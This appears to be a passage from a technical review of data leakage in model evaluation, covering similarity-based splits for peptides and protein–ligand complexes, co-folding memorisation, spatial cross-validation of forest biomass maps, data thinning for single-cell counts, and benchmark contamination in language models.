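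In a dense dataset, chains like this can join most of the examples into one component that can't be divided. Raising the similarity threshold breaks the chains but lets more closely related examples fall on opposite sides of the split. The alternative is to discard examples such as B, as Lavertu and colleagues' program, Refnd, does. It divides large components where the links are sparse, then deletes every training example that still has a link to a test example.

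They tested it on 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill microbes or stop them growing. The task was to predict how strongly each peptide acts against the bacterium *E. coli*. The average sizes of the final training, validation and test sets add up to about 8,870, so the clean split left out about a fifth of the data.

Lavertu and colleagues compared this split with a random one and with one based on MMseqs2, a popular tool for clustering sequences. MMseqs2 takes shortcuts to save time and left many test peptides more than 50% identical to a training peptide. All three training sets were the same size. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured strength, averaged over ten repetitions:

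| Split | Linear model | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2 clusters | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network's clear lead on the random split disappeared when the test peptides came from new families, so leakage affected the choice of model as well as the scores.

Comparing every pair takes time, because 11,059 peptides make about 61 million pairs. Refnd can instead use an approximate search whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. The search misses a few related pairs, so a small number of test peptides still had a close relative in training.

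### Pairs leak through either member

Splitting is harder when each example is a pair, such as two proteins that may interact. Suppose a researcher sets aside 20% of the proteins for testing. If proteins pair up at random, 64% of the pairs have both members among the training proteins, 32% have one, and 4% have neither. The pairs with one training protein don't belong in either set. If they go into the test set, a model may predict an interaction because the training protein interacted with most of its partners in the training data. For a strict split, the researcher has to discard these pairs or report results on them separately.

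*Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (2024) measured how much leakage the usual splits allow. The study drew five samples of about 50,000 interactions from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of molecular structures, and set aside 10% of each sample for testing. It then counted the test interactions whose contact surface, where the two proteins touch, was nearly identical to one in the training set:

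| What the split keeps apart | Test interactions with a near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|
| Individual interactions | 86% |
| PDB entries | 65% |
| Earlier and later entries | 61% |
| Groups of proteins with similar sequences | 30% |

For the last split, the researchers linked two proteins if they interacted or if their sequences fell into the same cluster at a 30% identity threshold, then kept each connected component in a single set. Almost a third of the test interactions still had a near-duplicate in the training set, because proteins with quite different sequences can have nearly the same contact surface. For example, two complexes matched closely in three dimensions although their proteins' sequences were only 26.5% similar. The study therefore recommends comparing the contact surfaces directly.

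Another task is to predict from sequences alone whether two proteins interact. *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau* compared models of varying complexity on data without known leakage, and none exceeded an accuracy of about 0.65. Their advantage over chance came from the representations of ESM-2, a language model pretrained on protein sequences, and the design of the model that used them made little difference. ESM-2's training data could also be a source of leakage. The results suggest that sequence-based models need other information, such as protein structures, though a plateau on one dataset doesn't establish a limit for all sequence-based methods.

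### Binding affinity

Drug researchers want to know how tightly a small molecule, called a ligand, binds to a protein. They often express this affinity as pK = −log₁₀K, where K is a concentration that is lower for tighter binding. A difference of one unit in pK is a tenfold difference in K. Researchers train many affinity-prediction models on PDBbind, a collection of about 19,000 protein–ligand complexes, and usually test them on CASF-2016, a benchmark of 285 complexes.

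Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, found that 49% of the complexes in the CASF benchmarks had a close relative in PDBbind. They counted a training complex as a close relative if it met three conditions:

- The two proteins have similar shapes, with a TM score above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- T + (1 − d) is above 0.8, where T is the chemical similarity of the ligands, from 0 to 1, and d is the distance between their positions in the aligned proteins, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).
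- The affinities differ by at most one unit of pK.

For example, two ligands with a chemical similarity of 0.6 meet the second condition if their positions differ by 0.5 ångströms (0.6 + (1 − 0.5) = 1.1), but not if they differ by 1.5 ångströms (0.6 + (1 − 1.5) = 0.1).

Graber and colleagues removed these relatives from the training data, along with complexes that had nearly the same ligand as a test complex and a similar affinity. This took out 4% of the training complexes. They removed another 7.8% because they closely resembled other training complexes, and called the result PDBbind CleanSplit. The table gives the typical prediction error on CASF-2016 in units of pK (the root-mean-square error):

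| Method | Using PDBbind | Using CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average affinity of the 5 most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average affinity of the 5 complexes with the most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, the researchers' own network | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

The first two methods only look up similar examples, yet on PDBbind they did about as well as some published neural networks. Pafnucy was far better than lookup on that data, but without the relatives its typical error rose from a factor of 11 to a factor of 30, not much better than lookup. GEMS without the protein, a partial-input baseline, had an error of 1.424 on PDBbind, lower than that of several published models that received both protein and ligand.

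CleanSplit may slightly exaggerate the effect of memorisation. Its filter keeps relatives whose affinity differs by more than one unit, which is a factor of ten, so that models can learn how small chemical changes affect binding. A model that copies the affinity of one of these relatives will be wrong by more than that factor, so it may score worse than if the filter had removed all relatives.

Removing relatives also seems to help models learn. Of the 285 test complexes, 144 had no close relative in PDBbind. GEMS had an error of 1.483 on these when it trained on all of PDBbind, and 1.367 when it trained on CleanSplit, even though CleanSplit is smaller. Graber and colleagues suggest that groups of near-identical training examples make a model more likely to memorise.

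Li, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Leak Proof PDBBind*, had found something similar with a different split, which limited the similarity between training and test complexes to 50% for protein sequences and 99% for ligands. The loose limit for ligands kept more data and let models train on similar ligands bound to different proteins. Models retrained on this split generally did better on a separate set of newer complexes. But the researchers had also removed poor structures and unusual molecules, so the split may not explain all of the improvement.

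Even CleanSplit leaves other complexes with similar proteins in the training data. For each of seven test proteins, *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) removed every training complex whose binding pocket (the hollow where the ligand sits) belonged to the same cluster as the test protein's. The correlation between GEMS's predictions and measured affinity was 0.815 on CASF-2016 but averaged 0.470 across the seven clusters, ranging from 0.236 to 0.717. Another model, GenScore, fell from 0.807 on CASF-2016 to 0.047 on one cluster.

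Part of that drop comes from the change of test. CASF-2016 covers 57 protein families, so a model can score higher by learning which proteins tend to bind their ligands tightly. A test within one cluster requires the model to rank ligands that bind to similar pockets. Pooling protein families can therefore raise a correlation, much as pooling hospitals raises an AUC.

### Where a ligand sits in a protein

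Co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with its ligand, including the ligand's pose (its position, orientation and shape). *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position in 80.5% of cases on PoseBusters, a widely used benchmark. Researchers usually test these models on structures published after the training data were collected, but laboratories keep publishing structures similar to earlier ones. The blog post *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* shows eight PoseBusters structures that are nearly identical to structures from before 2021.

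*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that records how similar each test structure is to the training data. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems published after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. To find the training structure most similar to each system, the researchers multiplied the share of the binding pocket that matches by the overlap between the two ligands' poses. If 90% of the pocket matches and the overlap is 40%, the similarity is 36%. A prediction succeeded if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its true position and the contacts between ligand and protein were accurate.

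All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell. The blog post describes the decline as almost linear, with success clearly below the usual 80–90% once similarity drops under 80%. The models usually found the right pocket even when they got the pose wrong. Most of the less similar test proteins still had a close relative in training, so the main difficulty was predicting a new pose in a pocket like those in the training data. A split based only on protein similarity would miss the leakage of similar poses. Škrinjar and colleagues found many cases in which proteins less than 40% identical, a common cutoff, had the same pocket and held their ligands in the same way.

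Škrinjar and colleagues partly addressed the possibility that unfamiliar structures are simply harder to predict. The decline persisted across pocket sizes and when they kept only one system from each cluster of similar ones. The models did better on unfamiliar structures whose ligands were common in the training data, such as molecules that many proteins use. This suggests that a shortage of varied examples for drug-like molecules is part of the problem. But adding more data of the same kind didn't solve it. Boltz-2 had over 25,000 more PDB entries to learn from than Boltz-1, which made more of the test structures familiar, but it did no better on those that remained unfamiliar.

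A public review of the preprint *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025) raised another possible leak. AlphaFold 3's developers used structures published after the training cutoff to choose between versions of the model, and some of these structures may be in Runs N' Poses. That could have made AlphaFold 3's scores too high, but it wouldn't explain why they fall as structures become less similar to the training data.

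### Binding sites that should not work

Another way to test for memorisation is to change the protein so that the ligand should no longer fit. In the preprint of *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025), Masters and colleagues replaced every amino acid within 3.5 ångströms of the ligand and asked AlphaFold 3 for a new prediction. They used glycine, which is tiny and removes most of the contacts, then phenylalanine, which is bulky and crowds the pocket, and finally amino acids with properties unlike the originals. The blog post gives the distance in ångströms between the predicted ligand and its position in the original, unaltered structure:

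| Protein and ligand | Original protein | Glycine | Phenylalanine | Dissimilar amino acids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FtsE with ATP | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| CYP109B4 with haem | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Lipid transfer protein with palmitate | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The ligand stayed close to its original position in every case, even though the altered pockets lacked the contacts that had held it there or had little room for it. Three proteins are a small sample, but the published study also altered ligands and found the same bias towards the original pose, with occasional partial shifts. A co-folding model always places the ligand somewhere, so its output can't indicate that the ligand doesn't bind. The results therefore show that the model's predictions depend too little on the atoms around the ligand, but they don't show how often this causes errors on real proteins.

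The blog post also describes a study by Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca that used 16 unaltered proteins, each with a main pocket and a second binding site elsewhere. The models often put ligands that belong in the second site into the main pocket. When the post repeated the test with Boltz-1, most of these ligands were more than 10 ångströms from their true position. The correct structures had probably been in the training data, so the models had not simply memorised each one. They seem to have learned where ligands usually bind in these proteins, a shortcut that works for most ligands but fails for those that bind elsewhere.

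### Evidence that co-folding models do generalise

*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports more favourable results. Mac1 is part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, and the researchers had determined hundreds of its structures with different ligands but not yet published them. The revised version, which replaces "557" with "hundreds of" in its title, uses 551 ligands, 489 of which had structures clear enough to check the predictions. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms and Boltz-2 placed 53%, compared with 40% for DOCK3.7, a conventional program that fits ligands into a fixed protein structure. AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how similar a ligand's chemical structure was to its closest match in the training data.

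This doesn't contradict Runs N' Poses, because the two studies measure similarity differently. Two molecules with different chemical structures can still place their key parts in the same position, and Runs N' Poses counts such poses as similar. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures were also public before the models' training cutoffs, and most of the new ligands belonged to four chemical groups. The Mac1 results are therefore good evidence that co-folding works for new ligands in a well-studied pocket, but weak evidence that it works in unfamiliar pockets. The models also rarely predicted how the protein changed shape, and AlphaFold 3 missed all 20 cases in which a loop of the protein had opened.

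Newer models have also improved on unfamiliar structures. Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025), in *Pearl*, added computer-generated protein–ligand structures to the training data. On a subset of Runs N' Poses, their model produced an accurate and physically possible pose for 85.2% of structures, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3, and it generally led on the structures least similar to the training data too. On 111 unpublished structures chosen to differ from public data, it succeeded on 62.0%, and the best comparable public model on 36.6%. A smaller version of the model improved steadily as the researchers added more computer-generated structures, which supports the view that variety in the training data matters.

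In these figures, a success means that at least one of five predictions is right. On PoseBusters, the best of five was right 84.7% of the time, while a single prediction chosen at random was right about 65% of the time. Someone who didn't know the true structure would have to choose between the five, and Dobles and colleagues found that using the confidence scores meant for this purpose was often no better than choosing at random. They also acknowledge that Pearl still shows signs of memorisation and is less accurate on unfamiliar structures.

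### A strict split or a curve

Researchers can handle related examples by removing them, as CleanSplit does, or by keeping them and plotting performance against similarity, as Runs N' Poses does. Plotting requires only the finished model and a list of its training examples. Removal requires retraining the model, which is expensive for large models and impossible for outsiders without the training code. Graber and colleagues wanted to retrain the leading affinity models but could retrain only two, because the others lacked public code, instructions or data.

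The main objection to strict splits is that they can be harder than real use. Chemists often improve a drug by making many variants of one molecule, so a model that works only for close relatives of known molecules can be useful. According to the blog post, developers of co-folding models argue that most drug discovery involves familiar proteins, while many others in the field believe most effort goes into new ones. Laboratories may also have some data on a new protein that they can use for training. In *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks*, further training on 25 complexes from the test protein's cluster raised GEMS's average correlation from 0.470 to 0.537.

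A curve lets readers on both sides of this disagreement calculate the figure they need. If s_b is the success rate in similarity range b, and w_b is the share of a user's own cases in that range, then

expected success = Σ w_b s_b, summed over all ranges.

Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a version of the benchmark without the most common ligands, has 603 structures with a similarity below 50% and 1,470 with a similarity above 50%. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of the first group and 80% of the second. Its overall score would be 65%, but a team should expect 35% if nine in ten of its structures are like those in the first group. This calculation works for success rates but not for correlations or AUCs, which depend on comparisons between examples in different similarity ranges.

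The unfamiliar end of a curve is often uncertain because it has few examples. Only 76 of the Polaris structures have a similarity below 20%, so a measured success rate of 25% for them would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Similarly, in one random split of Lavertu and colleagues' peptides, only 231 test peptides were at most 50% identical to any training peptide, compared with 1,494 that were at least 80% identical. The neural network had no advantage over the linear model for new families in the strict split, which had about 2,240 test peptides and ten repetitions, although its correlation on the 231 peptides was higher (0.498 versus 0.448).

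A curve also can't show how the model would have performed without the relatives in its training data. GEMS did better on unfamiliar complexes after training on CleanSplit, and a curve for the original model would not have shown that this was possible. Strict splits are therefore better for choosing between model designs or supporting a claim about new families. To decide whether to trust a finished model on a particular case, a curve is more useful.

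Researchers who use a strict split can base the similarity threshold on how the model will be used. Lavertu and colleagues recommend collecting examples of the kind the model will encounter, measuring how similar each is to its nearest training example, and choosing a threshold that gives the test set about the same range of similarities. A team that plans to modify known peptides might allow test peptides that are 80% identical to a training peptide, while a team looking for new families would need a much lower limit.

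## Data that depend on each other in time or space, or come as a single sample

Measurements taken over time or across a landscape resemble their neighbours, and this resemblance, called autocorrelation, fades gradually with distance, as with the drift in EEG recordings. Unlike patients and proteins, these measurements usually don't fall into groups that a researcher can try to keep on one side of a split. Some statistical models describe the dependence explicitly, but Roberts (2017) notes that many popular methods, such as random forests and neural networks, can't account for it. Researchers who use these methods have to deal with it when they split the data.

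### How neighbours leak across a random split

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 daily measurements of a lake's water level. Each day's deviation from the average is 0.9 times the previous day's deviation plus random noise, so levels d days apart have a correlation of 0.9^d. A model that receives only the date finds the nearest day in the training data and multiplies that day's deviation by 0.9^d, which is the best prediction from that day alone. This prediction explains 0.81^d of the variance in the level, which is 81% at one day, 12% at ten days and 1.5% at twenty.

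If the researcher holds out a random tenth of the days, about 99% of the test days have a training day immediately before or after them. The model therefore explains about 81% of the variation, although it contains no information about why the lake rises and falls.

Blocked cross-validation divides the data into blocks of consecutive days and holds out one block at a time. Days at the edge of a block still have close neighbours in the training data, so researchers often leave a gap, or buffer, of unused days on each side. With blocks of 100 days, the results for a block in the middle of the series are:

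| Split | Distance to the nearest training day | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth held out | 1 day for 99% of test days | 81% |
| Blocks, no gap | 1 to 50 days | 9% |
| Blocks, gap of 20 days on each side | 21 to 70 days | 0.1% |

Whether the 81% is misleading depends on how the researcher will use the model. If it will fill in occasional missing days, nearly every missing day will be close to a measured one, and 81% is the right figure. If it will forecast the level a month ahead, it will explain about 0.2%. A test of forecasting should also train the model only on data from before the test block, since later days won't be available in practice.

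### Forest biomass in central Africa

Researchers map the biomass of tropical forests (the mass of living trees above ground) by training a model on places where the biomass is known, then using satellite and climate data to predict it elsewhere. Two widely used maps made this way had good validation scores but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, argued that the validation was flawed.

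They used inventories of 11.8 million trees from logging concessions in five countries and averaged the biomass over squares of one kilometre. Biomass was correlated between squares up to about 120 km apart. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 9 satellite variables and 27 environmental ones. R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, and the error is the root-mean-square error:

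| Test | R² | Error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths held out | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Clusters up to 150 km across held out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model, always predicting the average | n/a | 82 |

They also held out one square at a time and removed every training square within a chosen radius of it. With no squares removed, R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 with a radius of 50 km and to almost zero beyond 100 km.

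A partial-input baseline, a random forest given only each square's coordinates, helped explain the drop. It did about as well as the full model, with or without a buffer. The satellite and environmental variables were also enough to predict a square's coordinates to within about 25 km. The full model could therefore use these variables to locate a square roughly and base its prediction on the biomass of nearby training squares.

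The common check for correlation between a model's errors in neighbouring places would have missed this. The errors would be correlated if the model lacked an important variable, but Ploton and colleagues found no such correlation after the random split, because the model's predictions already included the spatial pattern.

A published global map of nematode worms is another case. The original researchers reported an R² of 0.86 using 73 variables, but Ploton and colleagues got 0.80 using coordinates alone.

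### Whether spatial validation is too harsh

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They defined a map's accuracy as its average accuracy over every location in the mapped region. Many of those locations are close to a training point, so testing only on distant ones will exaggerate the map's error.

To show this, they needed to know the true biomass everywhere in a region, so they treated an existing map of a large part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They repeatedly drew samples of 500 training squares from the map, trained a random forest on each sample, and compared its actual error over the whole region with the estimates from cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation estimated the error with almost no bias when the training squares were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated it when they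 were clustered. The two spatial methods, which followed the procedure of Ploton and colleagues with a radius of 350 km, overestimated the error in all three cases, and the buffered method was the worst.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend testing on a separate probability sample, in which every location has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Some test points may lie beside training points, but only as often as locations across the map do, so the estimated error is unbiased. This is the best method when researchers can collect such a sample, but much of a tropical forest is hard to reach.

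In the central African example, the map's overall error depends on how much of the map is near the training data. Suppose every location is either near an inventory plot, where the model's error is 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or more than 100 km from one, where it is 82. Squared errors can be averaged, so if 90% of the map is near a plot, the overall error is √(0.9 × 56.5² + 0.1 × 82²) = 59.5, close to the result of the random split. If only 10% is near a plot, the overall error is 79.8, slightly worse than the result for held-out clusters.

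The plots in central Africa form dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them. Ordinary cross-validation was also too optimistic in the Amazon simulation when plots were distributed this way. The two papers therefore agree that an R² of 0.53 is likely to overstate the accuracy of such a map, but they disagree about the remedy. Wadoux and colleagues also object that the original study assessed a map rather than the relationship between biomass and the predictors. But the coordinates-only model does provide evidence about that relationship, and its result doesn't depend on the choice of buffer size.

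### Matching the split to the map

More recent methods choose the split according to where the model will make predictions. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, describe cases ranging from maps with training points everywhere to maps of regions with none. They measure the distance from each location on the map to the nearest training point. k-nearest neighbour distance matching (kNNDM) then searches for a split in which the distances between test and training points are similar to those measured across the map.

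For example, suppose three typical map locations are 5, 20 and 80 km from the nearest training point. One way to compare two sets of distances is the Wasserstein distance, which for lists of equal length is the average difference between them after sorting:

| Split | Distances from test to training points | Average difference from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2, 3 and 5 km | 32 km |
| Large blocks | 60, 90 and 150 km | 65 km |
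| Matched | 5, 25 and 70 km | 5 km |

The random split makes the test too easy, and the large blocks make it too hard. Lavertu and colleagues follow the same principle in their advice on choosing a similarity threshold for peptides.

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation and added one case where the samples missed some areas and another where the map covered a region with no training points. The matched split gave reliable estimates except for the new region, where even estimates from spatial blocks were too optimistic, because no split of the existing data can reproduce conditions that occur only elsewhere. Linnenbrink had helped develop kNNDM, and the test used one region and one kind of model, so kNNDM's performance in other settings is less certain.

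They recommend reporting no accuracy figure for places unlike the training data. They compare the predictor values at each location with those in the training data, and keep only locations that differ from the training data no more than the test points did during cross-validation. The estimated errors were closer to the true ones within this "area of applicability". A random split gives a better score, but that score applies to a much smaller area.

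Distance and predictor values don't capture every difference between places. For example, all the plots in central Africa came from logging concessions, so no spatial split of them can show how well the model would work in forests that companies never intended to log.

### When there is nothing to hold out

Some analyses cannot set observations aside for testing, because they estimate something separately for every observation. For example, single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. Researchers then group cells with similar counts into clusters, which may correspond to cell types, and have to decide how many clusters there are. Adding clusters always improves the fit to the data used for clustering, even when the extra clusters fit only noise.

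Holding out some of the cells doesn't provide an independent test of the clusters, because the held-out cells have no cluster labels and assigning them uses the same counts that are supposed to test the clusters. Neufeld, Popp and colleagues (2023), in *Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, simulated 100 cells that all came from one distribution, so the correct number of clusters was one. They clustered half the cells and assigned the other half to the resulting clusters. The error on the second half kept falling as they increased the number of clusters to ten.

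Another published check, just as misleading, clusters all the cells and then tests by cross-validation whether a classifier can predict each cell's cluster. With five clusters in the same simulated data, the classifier was right for 95% of the cells, because every cell had already helped to determine the clusters.

Data thinning avoids the problem by dividing each count into two parts. Every cell then appears in both the training and the test data, but with different molecules.

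### Splitting a count in two

Suppose a count X follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the standard model for the number of independent random events. The researcher assigns each of the X molecules to the training data with probability ε and to the test data otherwise. The training count X₁ is therefore a binomial draw from X, and the test count is X₂ = X − X₁. For X₁ to equal a and X₂ to equal b, the original count must be a + b and the draw must select a of them:

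P(X₁ = a, X₂ = b) = [e^(−λ) λ^(a+b) / (a+b)!] × [(a+b)! / (a! b!)] ε^a (1 − ε)^b.

The factor (a+b)! cancels. Writing e^(−λ) as e^(−ελ) e^(−(1−ε)λ) and grouping the terms gives

P(X₁ = a, X₂ = b) = [e^(−ελ) (ελ)^a / a!] × [e^(−(1−ε)λ) ((1−ε)λ)^b / b!].

The first factor is a Poisson probability with mean ελ, and the second is a Poisson probability with mean (1 − ε)λ. The joint probability is their product, so the counts are independent.

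For example, let λ = 10 and ε = 0.3, so that the two means are 3 and 7. The probability that X = 8 is 0.1126, and the probability that the draw then selects 2 of the 8 is 0.2965, so the pair (2, 6) has probability 0.1126 × 0.2965 = 0.0334. A Poisson variable with mean 3 equals 2 with probability 0.2240, and one with mean 7 equals 6 with probability 0.1490. The product of these two probabilities is also 0.0334.

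X₁ and X₂ are independent even though each molecule goes into only one of them. For a fixed total, a larger X₁ means a smaller X₂. But the total also varies, and a larger total tends to make both parts larger. Under a Poisson distribution, these two effects cancel exactly.

*Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to many other distributions, including the normal, gamma and binomial. In each of these families, adding two independent values gives another value from the same family. Thinning reverses the addition, but it works only if the rule for dividing a value doesn't depend on the unknown quantity of interest. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) points out that the Cauchy distribution fails this condition.

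### Choosing the number of clusters

To choose the number of clusters, a researcher thins every count in the table, clusters the cells by their training counts, and calculates each cluster's average training count for each gene. Multiplying these averages by (1 − ε)/ε gives predictions for the test counts. The researcher repeats this for different numbers of clusters and chooses the number with the smallest test error.

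Two cells of the same type might each have an expected count of 10 for one gene. If each molecule is assigned to the training or test set with equal probability, the first cell might get 8 training and 4 test molecules, and the second 3 and 6. With one cluster, the prediction for both cells is the mean training count, 5.5, and the total squared error on the test counts is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5. With two clusters, the predictions are 8 and 3, which fit the training counts perfectly but give a test error of 4² + 3² = 25, because the second cluster fits noise that doesn't recur in the test counts.

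ε sets how much of the information goes to training and how much to testing. In one simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, an even split left too little training data to detect the weakest of ten patterns, while using 80% for training revealed all ten. But if ε is too large, too little remains for the test. Splitting each count into five parts and testing on each in turn generally gave the right answer more often than a single split.

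### When the assumed distribution is wrong

The binomial draw produces independent parts only if the counts are Poisson. For any other count, the covariance between the parts is

Cov(X₁, X₂) = ε(1 − ε)(variance of X − mean of X).

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the covariance is zero. Real single-cell counts often vary more than this. Researchers commonly model them with the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is μ + μ²/b for a mean of μ, where a smaller b means more extra variation. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, derived the correlation between the two parts in this case. For an even split, their formula gives:

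| Variance divided by mean | Correlation between training and test counts |
|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 0.83 |

When the training and test counts are positively correlated, they share some noise, so clusters that fit noise look better than they should. In simulations with 1,000 cells and 1,000 genes, Neufeld and colleagues found that Poisson splitting still identified the right number of clusters when the variance was about twice the mean. When it was about six times the mean, the results were almost as bad as those from clustering and testing on the same counts.

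Their remedy makes the split more variable. For each count, they draw the training share at random from a beta distribution with parameters εb and (1 − ε)b, then assign the molecules using that share. If the counts are negative binomial and b is correct, the parts are independent again. In the same simulations, this method had its lowest error at the true number of clusters even when they estimated b from the data. But if b is too large, the parts are positively correlated, and if it is too small, they are negatively correlated, which makes the test too hard.

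Splitting normally distributed data requires the correct variance for the same reason. If the true variance is 4 and the researcher assumes 1, the two parts of an even split have a correlation of 0.6. If the researcher assumes 9, the correlation is −0.38.

### Data fission

In *Data fission* (2021), Leiner, Duan and colleagues proposed a broader method, partly for use on time series and networks. Splitting a time series by date means choosing a model on one period and testing it on another, while fission lets every date contribute to both steps. For a normally distributed measurement X, the researcher draws random noise Z with the same variance and calculates X + Z and X − Z. If X is 12 and Z is 1.5, the two parts are 13.5 and 10.5. Their covariance is the variance of X minus the variance of Z, which is zero, so the parts are independent. For normal and Poisson data, fission and thinning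 are equivalent apart from scaling.

Autocorrelation can also undermine this method. Suppose the random errors on adjacent days have a correlation of 0.9, but the researcher adds noise independently to each day. The two parts for one day are independent, but the first part for Monday and the second part for Tuesday have a correlation of 0.45. A flexible model can then predict Tuesday's test value partly from Monday's error. To prevent this, the researcher has to know or estimate how the errors are correlated between days and give the added noise the same correlations. A smooth trend in the underlying level doesn't cause this problem, because the method treats it as part of the mean.

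For other distributions, fission can produce two parts that depend on each other in a known way. A yes-or-no value, for example, can't be thinned into two informative independent parts. But a researcher can copy each value, flip the copy with a probability of 20%, choose a model using the copies, and test the model on the originals. If yes and no are equally common, an original is yes 80% of the time when its copy is yes, and the test has to account for this dependence.

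That makes the second step harder, because ordinary error measures no longer work. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) adds that researchers have less control over how much information goes to each step than with thinning. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (2024) shows that independent splits exist for many more distributions than the two the original paper had identified, so dependent parts are necessary less often than that paper suggested.

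### Quirks survive in both parts

Thinning removes the noise shared by the training and test data, but both keep the same underlying means, scaled by the known factors ε and 1 − ε. Any quirk in those means therefore appears in both.

Suppose a laboratory processes cells of one type in two batches, and the second batch captures half as many molecules from one gene. The mean counts are 20 and 10, so an even split gives means of 10 and 5 in each part. With many cells, one cluster predicts 7.5 for every cell and has an average squared test error of 13.75, of which 7.5 is unavoidable noise. Two clusters predict 10 and 5 and have an error of 7.5. The lower error under thinning correctly indicates that the difference between the clusters is more than noise, but the clusters are batches, and a researcher could easily report them as two types of cell.

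Neufeld and colleagues compare the two parts to the results of sequencing the same cells twice. Repeating the experiment with the same batches would reproduce the difference between the batches, so to detect this batch effect, researchers need cells of the same type from another batch or a record of which batch each cell came from.

The forest data would have the same problem. If Ploton and colleagues had divided each square's biomass measurement into two parts, every location would have been in both the training and the test data. The model given only coordinates would still have scored well, even though it could not predict biomass 100 km from the nearest plot.

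## When the training data are unknown

A researcher has to know which examples went into training to split related examples, or to hold out a source or a period. Evaluators of large language models usually don't know this, because developers rarely publish the text they collected from the internet. If the test is a public benchmark, copies of it were probably online when the developers collected that text.

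Researchers who can search the training data often find test items in it. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the published training data of the language model OLMo 2 for the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. A run of 15 words from the middle of the problem appeared in the data for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to contain one. A run of 25 words, which is very unlikely to match by chance, appeared for 77 of the 219 problems long enough.

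Such searches miss test items that have been reworded. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment by Yang et al. (2023) in which training on reworded items raised a fairly small model's test scores to GPT-4's level.

### Recall and familiarity

A model can benefit from its training data without having seen the test items. Angulo and colleagues distinguish four ways in which training data can inflate a score, each of which needs a different precaution:

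| What the training data contain | Example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The test item, in any wording | A benchmark question copied from a website | Keep the benchmark private |
| The source of the item | Published case reports behind a private medical benchmark | Control the sources, or write questions that combine several |
| The outcome that the item asks for | The discovery of a gene that the model is supposed to predict | Ask about events after the end of training |
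| Many items with the same pattern | Word problems with other names and numbers | Alter the items without changing the skill they require |

They add a fifth route, in which the model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web. Clean training data can't prevent that, so evaluators have to check each run.

In the first three rows, the model can recall the answer or the facts that determine it, whereas in the last row it has only become familiar with a kind of problem. For example, a model that has learned from thousands of exercises to multiply a train's speed by its travel time will solve a new exercise of this type, but may go wrong if the train stops for half an hour on the way. Angulo and colleagues call this contamination too, although neither the test items nor their answers were in the training data. They count prior access as contamination only if it lets a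 model reach the score without the ability the score is supposed to measure.

### Completing a problem from its first part

A popular test for recall is to give a model the first part of a benchmark problem and check whether it can write the rest. Anand reports that Wu et al. gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the words in each MATH-500 problem, and the model completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. On problems published after the model's training, the figure was near zero.

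But a model can sometimes guess the ending of a problem it has never seen. To measure how often this causes a false alarm, Anand tested seven models on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 40% or 60% of each problem shown, no model completed any problem exactly. With 80% shown, the models completed 8.6% exactly. Some of the models might have seen the 2025 problems, but the figure was 6.2% even for the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the first 80%.

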